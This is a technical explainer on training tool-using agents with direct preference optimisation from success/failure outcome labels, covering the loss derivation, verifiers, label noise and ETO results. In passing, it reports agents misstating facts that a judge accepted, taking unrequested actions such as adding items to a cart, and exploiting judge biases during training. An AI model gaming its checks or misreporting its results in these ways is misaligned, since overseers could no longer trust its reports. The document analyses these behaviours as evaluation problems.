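# Preference Optimisation from Outcome-Labelled Agent Trajectories

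## Agents, preferences and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model from comparisons. Each training example holds a context and two responses to it, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for single answers, with people picking the better of two. Developers have since applied it to agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools (a database query, a web search, a program) and reading the results. A program can often check whether an agent's run succeeded. The outcome can then replace the person's choice, with a successful run as the chosen response and a failed run at the same task as the rejected one.

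### A run at a task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that serves customers of an invented airline or shop, with a second language model playing the customer. The airline's agent has a written policy to follow and thirteen tools, six of which change the booking database. In one example, a customer wants to change a flight booked in basic economy, the cheapest fare. The policy forbids this change but lets customers cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it.

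A run at such a task might begin with the customer asking to fly a day later. The agent asks for a user ID and a reservation number, looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket bought that morning. This fare allows no changes, but the tool for changing flights does not check fare rules and would accept the change, so the agent has to apply the policy itself. It tells the customer that the ticket can't be changed and offers to cancel the booking and make a new one. It searches for flights, lists the details, waits for a yes, cancels the old reservation, books the new one and confirms. The customer has no further requests and the run ends.

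The agent's tool calls and its messages to the customer are its actions. The database records and the customer's replies are its observations. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents on the same test, treats the task as a partially observable decision process: the agent has to act without seeing the whole state, which includes the database and also whatever the customer wants but has not yet mentioned. The full record of the run, from the instruction to the last message, is its trajectory. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) writes it as

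$$\tau = (x_0, y_0, x_1, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}, x_T),$$

where $x_t$ is the text in front of the agent at step $t$ and $y_t$ is what the agent produces there. When the run is over, the trajectory receives one mark, $R(\tau)$, equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the outcome label. In τ-bench a program assigns it, mainly by comparing the final database with the one that correct handling would leave behind. The flight run contains perhaps a dozen actions, and the label carries no information about which of them mattered.

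### Learning a reward from people's choices

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its mathematics makes sense only with that background. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a model's writing as a chain of decisions, in which the text so far is the state and each next token (a word or a piece of one) is an action. This description has no reward. Nobody has a formula for whether an answer is helpful or a summary is good, so developers have to estimate the reward from human data.

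*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025; November 2026 edition), describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly.

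A person's choice gives an order and no scores, so fitting the reward model takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

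The probability that a person prefers one answer to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, which the DPO derivation uses later. Developers fit the reward model by maximising the probability it assigns to the choices people made, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over pairs with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$.

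The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. For any response, the log-ratio is the log of its probability under the trained model minus the log of its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the trained model's own responses, so it measures how far training has moved the model from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the trained model may produce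 only a few high-scoring answers.

This process works, but it needs a lot of memory and developers find it hard to tune. The reinforcement learning stage keeps four models in memory at once, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO pursues the same objective with neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. The derivation starts by taking the reward $r$ as known and asking what the best model would look like. For a single prompt, writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into

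$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by taking the reference model's probabilities and scaling each one up or down according to its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

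The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the trained model $\pi$, only the KL divergence needs to be minimised. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal model is $\pi^*$.

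In this formula, a smaller $\beta$ means that the same difference in reward moves the optimal model further from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally probable under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. The optimal model gives the better answer 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

The closed form is of little direct use, because computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every text the model could write. But it also works in reverse. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it:

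$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in each and cancels:

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

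Dropping the constant loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal model. What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\pi^*$ stands, and to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With $h_\theta(x,y)$ standing for the log-ratio, $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the DPO loss is

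$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y^+) - h_\theta(x,y^-)\,]\big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the loss for fitting a reward model, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. Researchers call this product the implicit reward.

The derivation makes two idealising assumptions: that the model can represent any probability distribution, whereas a real network with finite data only approximates the optimum, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also covers only one prompt and one response. Many-turn runs need further care because much of the text in a trajectory comes from tools and customers rather than the agent.

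In practice, the reference model is nearly always the model that DPO starts from. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a system for training tool-using agents, for example, fine-tunes a model on example runs, freezes a copy as the reference and trains the original with DPO. The frozen copy's probabilities never change, so developers can compute them once over the whole dataset and store them. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory use by half.

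### One pair in numbers

Take a single pair with $\beta = 0.1$. Partway through training, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response a log-ratio of −3. The trained model therefore gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it ($e^2$), and gives the rejected response about a twentieth ($e^{-3}$). The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the margin between them is

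$$0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5.$$

The preference probability is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. When training began, the two models were identical, so both log-ratios were 0, the preference probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

The gradient of the loss shows how training moves the model. For each pair it is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\;\nabla_\theta\big[\,h_\theta(x,y^+) - h_\theta(x,y^-)\,\big].$$

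A training step moves down this gradient, favouring the chosen response over the rejected one, and the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ scales the step. That factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 for the pair above. It would be 0.62 if the model had ranked the responses the wrong way round, with a margin of −0.5. Pairs that the model still gets wrong therefore have more influence than pairs it has already learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

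Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5 and the same loss, because the loss depends only on the gap between them, even though the chosen response has become less probable than it was before training. Lambert reports that in real runs the probabilities of both responses often fall, and that the rejected response's probability falls more.

### Putting the outcome in place of the person

The DPO loss needs pairs with one side marked as chosen, but a person doesn't have to do the marking. For agents, developers increasingly use the outcome to decide which side is chosen.

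One reason is cost. Xiao and colleagues call high-quality pairwise annotation cost-prohibitive, and Lambert recalls that well-funded companies could afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million while groups working in the open could not. People also disagree, even over short texts. Volunteers who compared summaries of forum posts for Rafailov and colleagues agreed with each other 65% of the time when both summaries came from strong systems, and 87% of the time when one system was clearly worse.

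Agent runs are much harder to compare than summaries. Yao and colleagues note that two good runs at the same task can look very different, and that judging them may require end users to say whether the problem was solved and domain experts to say whether the agent followed the rules. In one of their failed runs, a shop customer wants to exchange a desk lamp for a less bright one. The agent searches the catalogue, offers two lamps, explains that the order allows only one exchange, gets a clear yes and processes the exchange. The customer thanks it, but the new lamp is of medium brightness, the same as the old one. A person skimming the transcript would see courteous, competent service and miss the error, which a comparison of database records catches.

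When a program can check the result, the check also takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, justifies choosing automatic checks over human feedback on the grounds that each training prompt has an unambiguous test of correctness, so training needs no reward model, whose noise could swamp the training signal. This is slightly overstated, since the report also lists a language-model judge among its checks, for grading free-form answers. Automatic checks also shift human work from giving feedback to writing tasks and checks. Yao and colleagues, for example, revised the instructions for their shop tasks by hand and ran every task more than 40 times to make sure each had only one correct final state.

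Using outcomes in place of choices assumes that the check captures what the developers want. Yao and colleagues concede that theirs may not. For example, an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm. Pairing two whole runs also treats everything in the successful run as preferable to everything in the failed one. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), which applies the Bradley-Terry model to entire trajectories, acknowledges that every action then receives the same supervision regardless of what it contributed.

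Direct preference optimisation also assumes that preferences are uncertain. If people prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, the loss over their votes is lowest at a margin of about 0.85, and widening the margin further raises it. Outcome labels always rank a success above a failure, so the loss for that pair keeps falling as the margin grows. Human datasets with one vote per pair have the same weakness, though disagreement over similar pairs reduces it.

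Finally, the method needs the same model to sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at the same task, because the outcome label can't rank two successes or two failures. Agents have often varied in this way. The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested, built on GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight tries was below 25%. This inconsistency is useful for making pairs, but it also means that part of the difference between a success and a failure may be luck.

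### Other ways to train on the same runs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example trajectories token by token. An older name for this is behaviour cloning. The examples may come from people, a stronger model or the model itself, and developers normally compute the loss only on the agent's own words and tool calls, not on the observations. Nearly every agent's training begins with SFT, which teaches the format of tool calls and habits such as checking intermediate results.

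Training on successes only is SFT with a filter. The current model attempts each task several times, then trains on the runs that pass the outcome check. Lambert describes the general technique as rejection sampling, usually with a reward model as the filter and 10 to 30 or more attempts per prompt. It is simple and robust, but it discards the failed runs, which DPO would use as rejected responses, so the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid.

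In online reinforcement learning, the current model keeps producing new runs and learning from their rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a common version in which the model makes a group of attempts at each task. Each attempt's reward, minus the average reward of the others, determines whether training makes that attempt more or less probable. If one run in four succeeds, it gets +1 and each failure gets −⅓. Groups in which every run earned the same reward are left out, for the same reason that DPO cannot make a pair from two successes. The important difference is that ordinary DPO learns from a fixed collection of runs, which resemble the model's present behaviour less and less as the model changes. Developers can collect new runs and repeat the process, but DPO then loses some of its simplicity.

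Xiao and colleagues recommend DPO when computing resources are limited and the difference between better and worse is clear, and reinforcement learning for long tasks and complex reasoning. Agents with outcome labels are an awkward case under this advice because the labels make the difference clear, but the tasks are long.

In 2026 reinforcement learning has a larger role than DPO. Lambert reports that it takes a growing share of the computing power used to train leading models, and that DPO and related methods perform slightly worse in controlled comparisons. Two recent training recipes have no DPO stage. Mellum2 goes straight from SFT to online reinforcement learning on about 260,000 prompts, and *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model for mathematics and agentic search, also follows SFT with reinforcement learning. The companies behind the most capable models do not publish full recipes, so what they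 do with outcome-labelled pairs is largely unknown.

DPO is still used because it takes little compute and is easy to control, and because, as Lambert argues, the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm. Work on tool-using agents in 2026 shows how small the datasets can be. *Davinci-Tool* uses 1,150 pairs. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) uses 161, on a successor to the airline and shop test. Over 375 tasks, a graph that guides the agent's choice of tools while it runs raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338, and adding DPO raised it to 0.355. DPO therefore added about six solved tasks, on the same benchmark that supplied the training pairs. That gain is modest, though 161 pairs is also very little compared with what a reinforcement learning run requires.

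## Labelling a run as a success or a failure

A program can label τ-bench runs fairly easily, because the shop and the airline are simulations and every order is a row in a database. Other tasks produce a written answer, a code change or a page on a live website, and each needs a different kind of check. All of these checks mislabel some runs, and those errors carry over into the preference pairs.

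### Kinds of outcome check

When a task asks for a fact, the check can compare the agent's final answer with a stored correct one and ignore the rest of the run. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked only to compare two shops' delivery terms for a car part but also put the part in a shopping cart. An answer match would pass this run if the agent reported the terms correctly. Exact matching can also fail a run that should pass. For example, a program that expects 5.95 dollars will reject an answer of 6.

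A language model can instead compare the response with the reference answer, which tolerates rewording but works only where a question has one right answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested this with Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities for yes/no questions without writing any text. When the model had to pick the correct one of two responses, giving it a reference answer raised its accuracy from 67% to 88%. On instruction-following tasks, which have no single right answer, it had to pick the best of four responses. The same method scored 28%, against 25% for guessing, and a checklist of yes/no questions scored 50%.

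Comparing the final database with a target state checks what the agent did as well as what it reported, and any stray change fails the run. This method usually errs by rejecting a good run that ended in a different but acceptable state. If a customer asks for any aisle seat and the target state has 14C, an agent that books 12C fails. The hand revision of τ-bench's tasks was meant to rule out such cases. The comparison also misses anything the database doesn't record, such as a skipped confirmation.

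For coding agents, the check is usually a set of tests that run the changed code and compare its behaviour with what the task requires. If the task is to stop a program from crashing on 29 February, tests that cover only 2024 will pass a patch that handles only that year. Tests can also reject correct work, for example by requiring an exact error message that was not specified in the task.

Another approach is to write assertions, which are individual facts that must hold when the run ends. For the task "move Thursday's meeting to Friday and tell Priya", the assertions might be that the meeting is now on Friday, that the Thursday slot is empty and that the sent folder holds a message to Priya. Unlike a full comparison of records, these assertions allow the wording of the message to vary. But an agent that also deletes Friday's other meeting will pass unless an assertion forbids it, and nobody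 can list every possible side effect in advance.

Many tasks on live websites have no database to inspect and no single right answer. For these tasks, developers give a language model the record of the run and ask whether the agent succeeded. This method works for almost any task, but the verdict depends heavily on which parts of the record the judge receives. The judge that comes with WebVoyager, a test of web agents, gets screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions. WebJudge, a later system, gets the actions and a few selected screenshots but no final answer. A judge's typical error is to accept a plausible but false account. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, when the page the agent had opened gave 2.8%.

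### A verifier for computer-use agents

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, built a more careful judge for agents that use websites by clicking and typing. Their Universal Verifier gives every run an outcome label and a process score. The outcome label is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is a numerical process label, from 0 to 1, that measures how well the agent acted in the circumstances. It is the points the agent earned on a list of criteria, divided by the points available on the criteria that applied.

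The two marks come apart mainly when the website gets in the way. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall keeps its full process score, but the outcome is a failure because the user has nothing. Sold-out items and closed businesses work the same way. The process score does fall if the agent picks the wrong product, invents facts or gives up after one attempt. (An agent can also reach the goal through poor work. Such lucky passes get their own treatment later.)

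The verifier writes its criteria from the task alone. In early versions, a single model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run, and it tended to write criteria that the run would meet. The verifier next rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the best few per criterion, so that it doesn't miss a decisive screen in the middle of a long run. It scores the criteria once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots, and a gap between the two scores suggests that the agent made something up. It then checks for unrequested side effects in a separate pass before giving its outcome verdict. This process takes a lot of compute, with 65 model calls for a run with 47 screenshots.

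Graders should also deduct points for a mistake only once. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. It lost points for choosing Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's labels with human labels on 140 runs marked by in-house experts and 106 marked by outside annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives the results for outcome labels, with the in-house runs first.

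| Judge | Agreement (κ) | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The older judges ran on older models, but this explains only part of the gap. When run on the same model as the Universal Verifier, WebVoyager's judge accepted far fewer failures (10% and 28%), but its agreement rose only to 0.43 and 0.36.

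The outside runs are the fairer test, because Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier against the in-house ones. On these outside runs, two people judging the same run agreed with each other at 0.53 to 0.57, and Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree among themselves. However, the annotators judged each run twice, before and after reading the verifier's reasoning. In a separate breakdown, their agreement with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63 after they read it, and 31 of the 34 verdicts they changed went from success to failure. Some of these changes may reflect deference to the verifier, but one annotator's comments describe real oversights. For example, one agent found a list of maps but never gave it to the user, and another set every filter correctly for a used Porsche but missed a cheaper car in the results.

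People agreed less about process (0.36 to 0.45) than about outcome, which is an argument for training on outcomes where possible.

The choice of check can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. On WebVoyager's tasks, the benchmark's judge passed 75% of the runs by Fara-7B, a small computer-use model, while the Universal Verifier passed 38%. The true rate is probably between the two, since the Universal Verifier rejects nearly a third of real successes. Even so, a developer who relied on the benchmark's judge would put many failed runs on the chosen side of preference pairs.

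### How accurate current model judges are

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) contains 1,302 web-agent runs labelled by experts. It measures judges by precision (the share of accepted runs that succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs that the judge accepts). At publication, no judge exceeded 70% precision.

Subramanian tested newer judges in late 2026 on 292 of these runs, of which 32% were successes. The judges received the goal, the agent's steps and the text of the final page, without screenshots. Precision ranged from 65 to 89% and recall from 35 to 88% across Kev-4B and four configurations of general-purpose language models, compared with 59 to 89% and 35 to 89% across all eighteen judges. Precision has improved since 2025, but the judges that rarely accept a failure also reject many successes. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest precision but accepted only 54% of the successful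 runs, while Kev-4B accepted 88% of them with a precision of 65%.

Part of that difference comes from how strict each judge is. Kev-4B returns a probability of success, and the test counted anything above 0.5 as a pass. Subramanian raised this threshold until Kev-4B's precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, at about 81%. Kev-4B's recall then fell to 29%, against 65% for GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 is also better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. Every judge did badly at spotting unintended side effects.

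The expert labels are not perfect either. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 AgentRewardBench runs labelled successful, and the expert rejected 8 of them. In one, the agent was asked to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. Stricter guidelines explain some of the disagreement, but the labels are still uncertain enough that small differences in precision between judges are weak evidence that one judge is better.

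### What label errors do to pairs

Suppose that a share $s$ of runs truly succeed, and that the check accepts a share $a$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures. Then the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, $p$, and the share of rejected runs that really failed, $q$, are

$$p = \frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)f}, \qquad q = \frac{(1-s)(1-f)}{(1-s)(1-f) + s(1-a)}.$$

If $s = 30\%$, $a = 90\%$ and $f = 10\%$, then out of 100 runs, the check accepts 27 of the 30 successes and 7 of the 70 failures, so 79% of the accepted runs are real successes. It rejects 3 successes and 63 failures, so 95% of the rejected runs are real failures.

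A pair of one accepted and one rejected run is in the right order if both labels are correct, which has probability $pq$, or about 76%. Both labels are wrong in about 1% of pairs, and DPO then trains the model towards the failure. In the remaining 23%, the two runs had the same true outcome. Most of these (20% of all pairs) are two failures, one of which the check wrongly accepted.

False acceptances do more harm here than false rejections because failures are more common than successes. Cutting false acceptances from 10% to 1% would raise the share of correctly ordered pairs from 76% to 93%. Accepting 99% of successes, with false acceptances still at 10%, would raise it only to 81%. If an agent usually fails, a strict check therefore produces better pairs, although it leaves fewer accepted runs to build them from.

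By the same arithmetic, if the AgentRewardBench runs were paired at random, Opus 5.5's labels would order about 73% of pairs correctly and reverse 2%. The other 25% would have no true difference between the two runs. For Kev-4B's labels, the figures would be 61%, 2% and 37%.

In real data, however, both runs in a pair come from the same task, and tasks differ in difficulty. With the original check, if the agent solves a task 5% of the time, only about a third of the pairs are in the right order, and nearly all the rest contain two failures. If the agent solves the task 90% of the time, about half the pairs are in the right order and the other half contain two successes. An average error rate over a whole dataset doesn't show these differences between tasks.

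### Scores, thresholds and tasks without pairs

Some checks return a score instead of a yes or no. A patch may pass seven tests out of ten, and the process scores of Rosset and colleagues run from 0 to 1. Scores are usually turned into labels by setting a threshold, which was 0.8 for those process scores. With that threshold, runs that score 0.81 and 0.79 make a pair, but runs that score 0.75 and 0.10 do not, because both count as failures. Two annotators scoring the same run differed by 0.21 on average, so a gap of 0.02 is too small to show which run was better.

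Developers can instead pair any two runs of the same task whose scores differ by some minimum, say 0.3. This also yields pairs from tasks that no run fully solved, but it assumes that a higher score means real progress, though a program that passes nine tests out of ten may still be unusable. The standard DPO loss also ignores the size of the score gap, so pairs with small and large gaps count equally unless developers add weights.

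Scores need a fine enough scale to separate the runs. When Subramanian had language models rate sixteen answers to the same question from 1 to 6, an average of 10 to 15 answers tied for the top score. On a scale from 1 to 100, only 2 to 4 tied, and Opus 5.5's top-rated answer was correct on 91% of questions, up from 67%.

When runs are labelled only as successes or failures, a preference pair needs one of each from the same task. If the agent succeeds with probability $s$ and makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance of getting both is $1 - s^n - (1-s)^n$. With eight attempts, this chance is 99% at a success rate of 50%, but only 34% at 5% or 95%. The training pairs therefore come mostly from tasks of medium difficulty, and extra attempts raise the chance only slowly for very easy or very hard tasks.

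An imperfect check can also produce pairs where there should be none. If the agent cannot do a task at all and the check accepts 10% of failures, eight attempts will yield at least one accepted run 57% of the time. Training on any pair from that task then rewards a failed run for passing the check. Tasks with a single accepted run among many rejected ones are a good place to start reading transcripts by hand.

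### How much noise DPO tolerates

Most research on this question uses pairs of single answers with deliberately corrupted labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 pairs, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them. They compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original pairs, so a 50% win rate would mean no loss. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of pairs swapped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

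In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in which they mismatched responses as well as flipping labels. Accuracy at ranking held-out pairs fell from 53.9% with clean data to 50.1% with 20% of pairs corrupted, and to 43.0%, below chance, with 40% corrupted.

Agent pairs have a different mix of errors, with few reversals and many pairs that have no true difference. Labelling such a pair at random is equivalent to flipping it half the time, so the 23% of pairs like this in the worked example should do roughly as much damage as flipping 12% of pairs. Adding the reversed pairs brings the equivalent flip rate to about 13%, which would cause a noticeable but moderate loss in Luo and colleagues' test. This conversion is rough and assumes that the check's mistakes are random.

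Mistakes that follow a pattern do not average out. If a judge tends to accept long, confident final messages, many chosen runs will end with one, and DPO will make them more common. An agent can learn to exploit such a weakness during training, which a later section covers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested patterned errors by flipping pairs according to length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change to the model could reverse, and this helped with both random and length-based flips.

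Other corrections start from an estimate of the flip rate, $\epsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one of them, robust DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^-, y^+)}{1 - 2\epsilon}.$$

The second term is the loss with the labels swapped, and subtracting it cancels the average effect of the flips. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the labels are pure noise and the denominator is zero. When Luo and colleagues gave this method the true flip rate, it recovered part of the lost performance, with win rates of 49.4%, 46.6% and 40.0%.

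A single rate cannot identify which pairs are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied, the same three kinds as in the calculation above, and uses the margin of the model in training as evidence. Where the model strongly agrees with the label, training proceeds as usual. Where it strongly disagrees, the method trains towards the opposite label, and where the margin is near the middle, the method keeps it small. Plain DPO runs first because the margins carry little information at the start. In the experiment closest to the errors in agent pairs, Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with exact ties. Their model's answers beat those of plain DPO trained on the same data 68.5% of the time, up from about 58% without the added ties.

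Jia and colleagues instead discard any pair in a batch whose gradient points against the average of the others, which assumes that most of the batch is right. Held-out accuracy was 56.8% on clean data, 55.4% with 20% of the data corrupted and 52.0% with 40%. Cho and colleagues object that this wastes information, since a reversed pair is still useful once its labels are swapped. The objection is weaker for outcome labels, where reversed pairs are rare and most bad pairs contain no useful information to recover.

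It is unclear how well any of these methods finds the bad pairs. Luo and colleagues prove that a single label cannot reliably reveal a flip when the preference is weak, even if the true preferences are known. The best possible test errs 27% of the time at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Their own method flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs, and at least half of its flags were wrong. They also reran PLC-DPO and found that its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet its win rate stayed near 54% at every flip rate. Cho and colleagues' own diagnostics are more favourable, but the gain may come largely from gentler training.

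Robust methods can also lower performance when the labels are clean. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares plain DPO with two robust variants on writing reward functions for health-worker programmes. With clean labels, it reports a win rate of 55.0% for plain DPO and 40.0% and 35.3% for the variants. With moderate noise, the order reversed, with plain DPO at 45.0% and the variants at 54.8% and 63.9%.

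Developers can often check an agent run a second time. Suppose two checks each have the error rates of the worked example and err independently. Keeping only the runs on which they agree discards 18% and raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 76% to 97%. Two judges built on similar models will probably make many of the same mistakes, so combining a judge with a database query or a test is likely to come closer to 97%.

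## Training on pairs of whole trajectories

The most direct way to use outcome labels is to apply DPO to pairs of complete runs of the same task. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin et al., 2024) turns this idea into a repeatable procedure for language-model agents, called Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO). Several later methods extend ETO or use it as a baseline.

### Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization

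ETO begins with SFT on expert trajectories. The resulting agent attempts each training task once, and Song and colleagues compare its reward with the expert run's on the same task. The run with the higher reward becomes the chosen response and the other the rejected one. If the rewards are equal, they drop the pair. They then train the agent with DPO, using a frozen copy from the start of the round as the reference model. The trained agent attempts the tasks again, which produces new pairs, and the cycle repeats.

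In one shopping task, a customer wants a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for under $40. The agent trained only with SFT searches, opens a three-piece set, decides it doesn't need to select an option and buys it, for a reward of 0.5. The agent trained with ETO takes almost the same path to the same product but clicks the "3pcs" option before buying it, which raises the reward to 1.

Song and colleagues tested ETO in three simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that matches a description, and expert runs average about 5 turns. ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments in text (about 14 turns), and ALFWorld does the same for household chores (about 10 turns). WebShop and ScienceWorld give partial credit between 0 and 1, while ALFWorld gives only success or failure. The table shows average reward, multiplied by 100, for agents built on Llama-2-7B-Chat.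 The "new" columns cover unfamiliar versions of the tasks, such as boiling lead when the training task was to boil water.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld (new) | ALFWorld | ALFWorld (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT plus the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

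Adding the agent's own successful runs to the SFT data helped only a little, so the failed runs seem to have contributed something that more imitation did not. The largest gain over SFT, 12 points, came on the new ScienceWorld tasks, although the share of those tasks the agent completed rose only from 73.5% to 78.2%. On WebShop, the share of tasks with full reward rose from 33% to 37.5%, or nine more tasks out of 200.

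PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an online reinforcement learning algorithm. Song and colleagues attribute its collapse on ALFWorld to unstable training with success-or-failure rewards. We can infer little from that result about online reinforcement learning in 2026, which uses different algorithms and far stronger starting models. The models in the table are also old. Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and the comparison between training methods now matters more than the fact that ETO lifted it above GPT-4 in all five columns.

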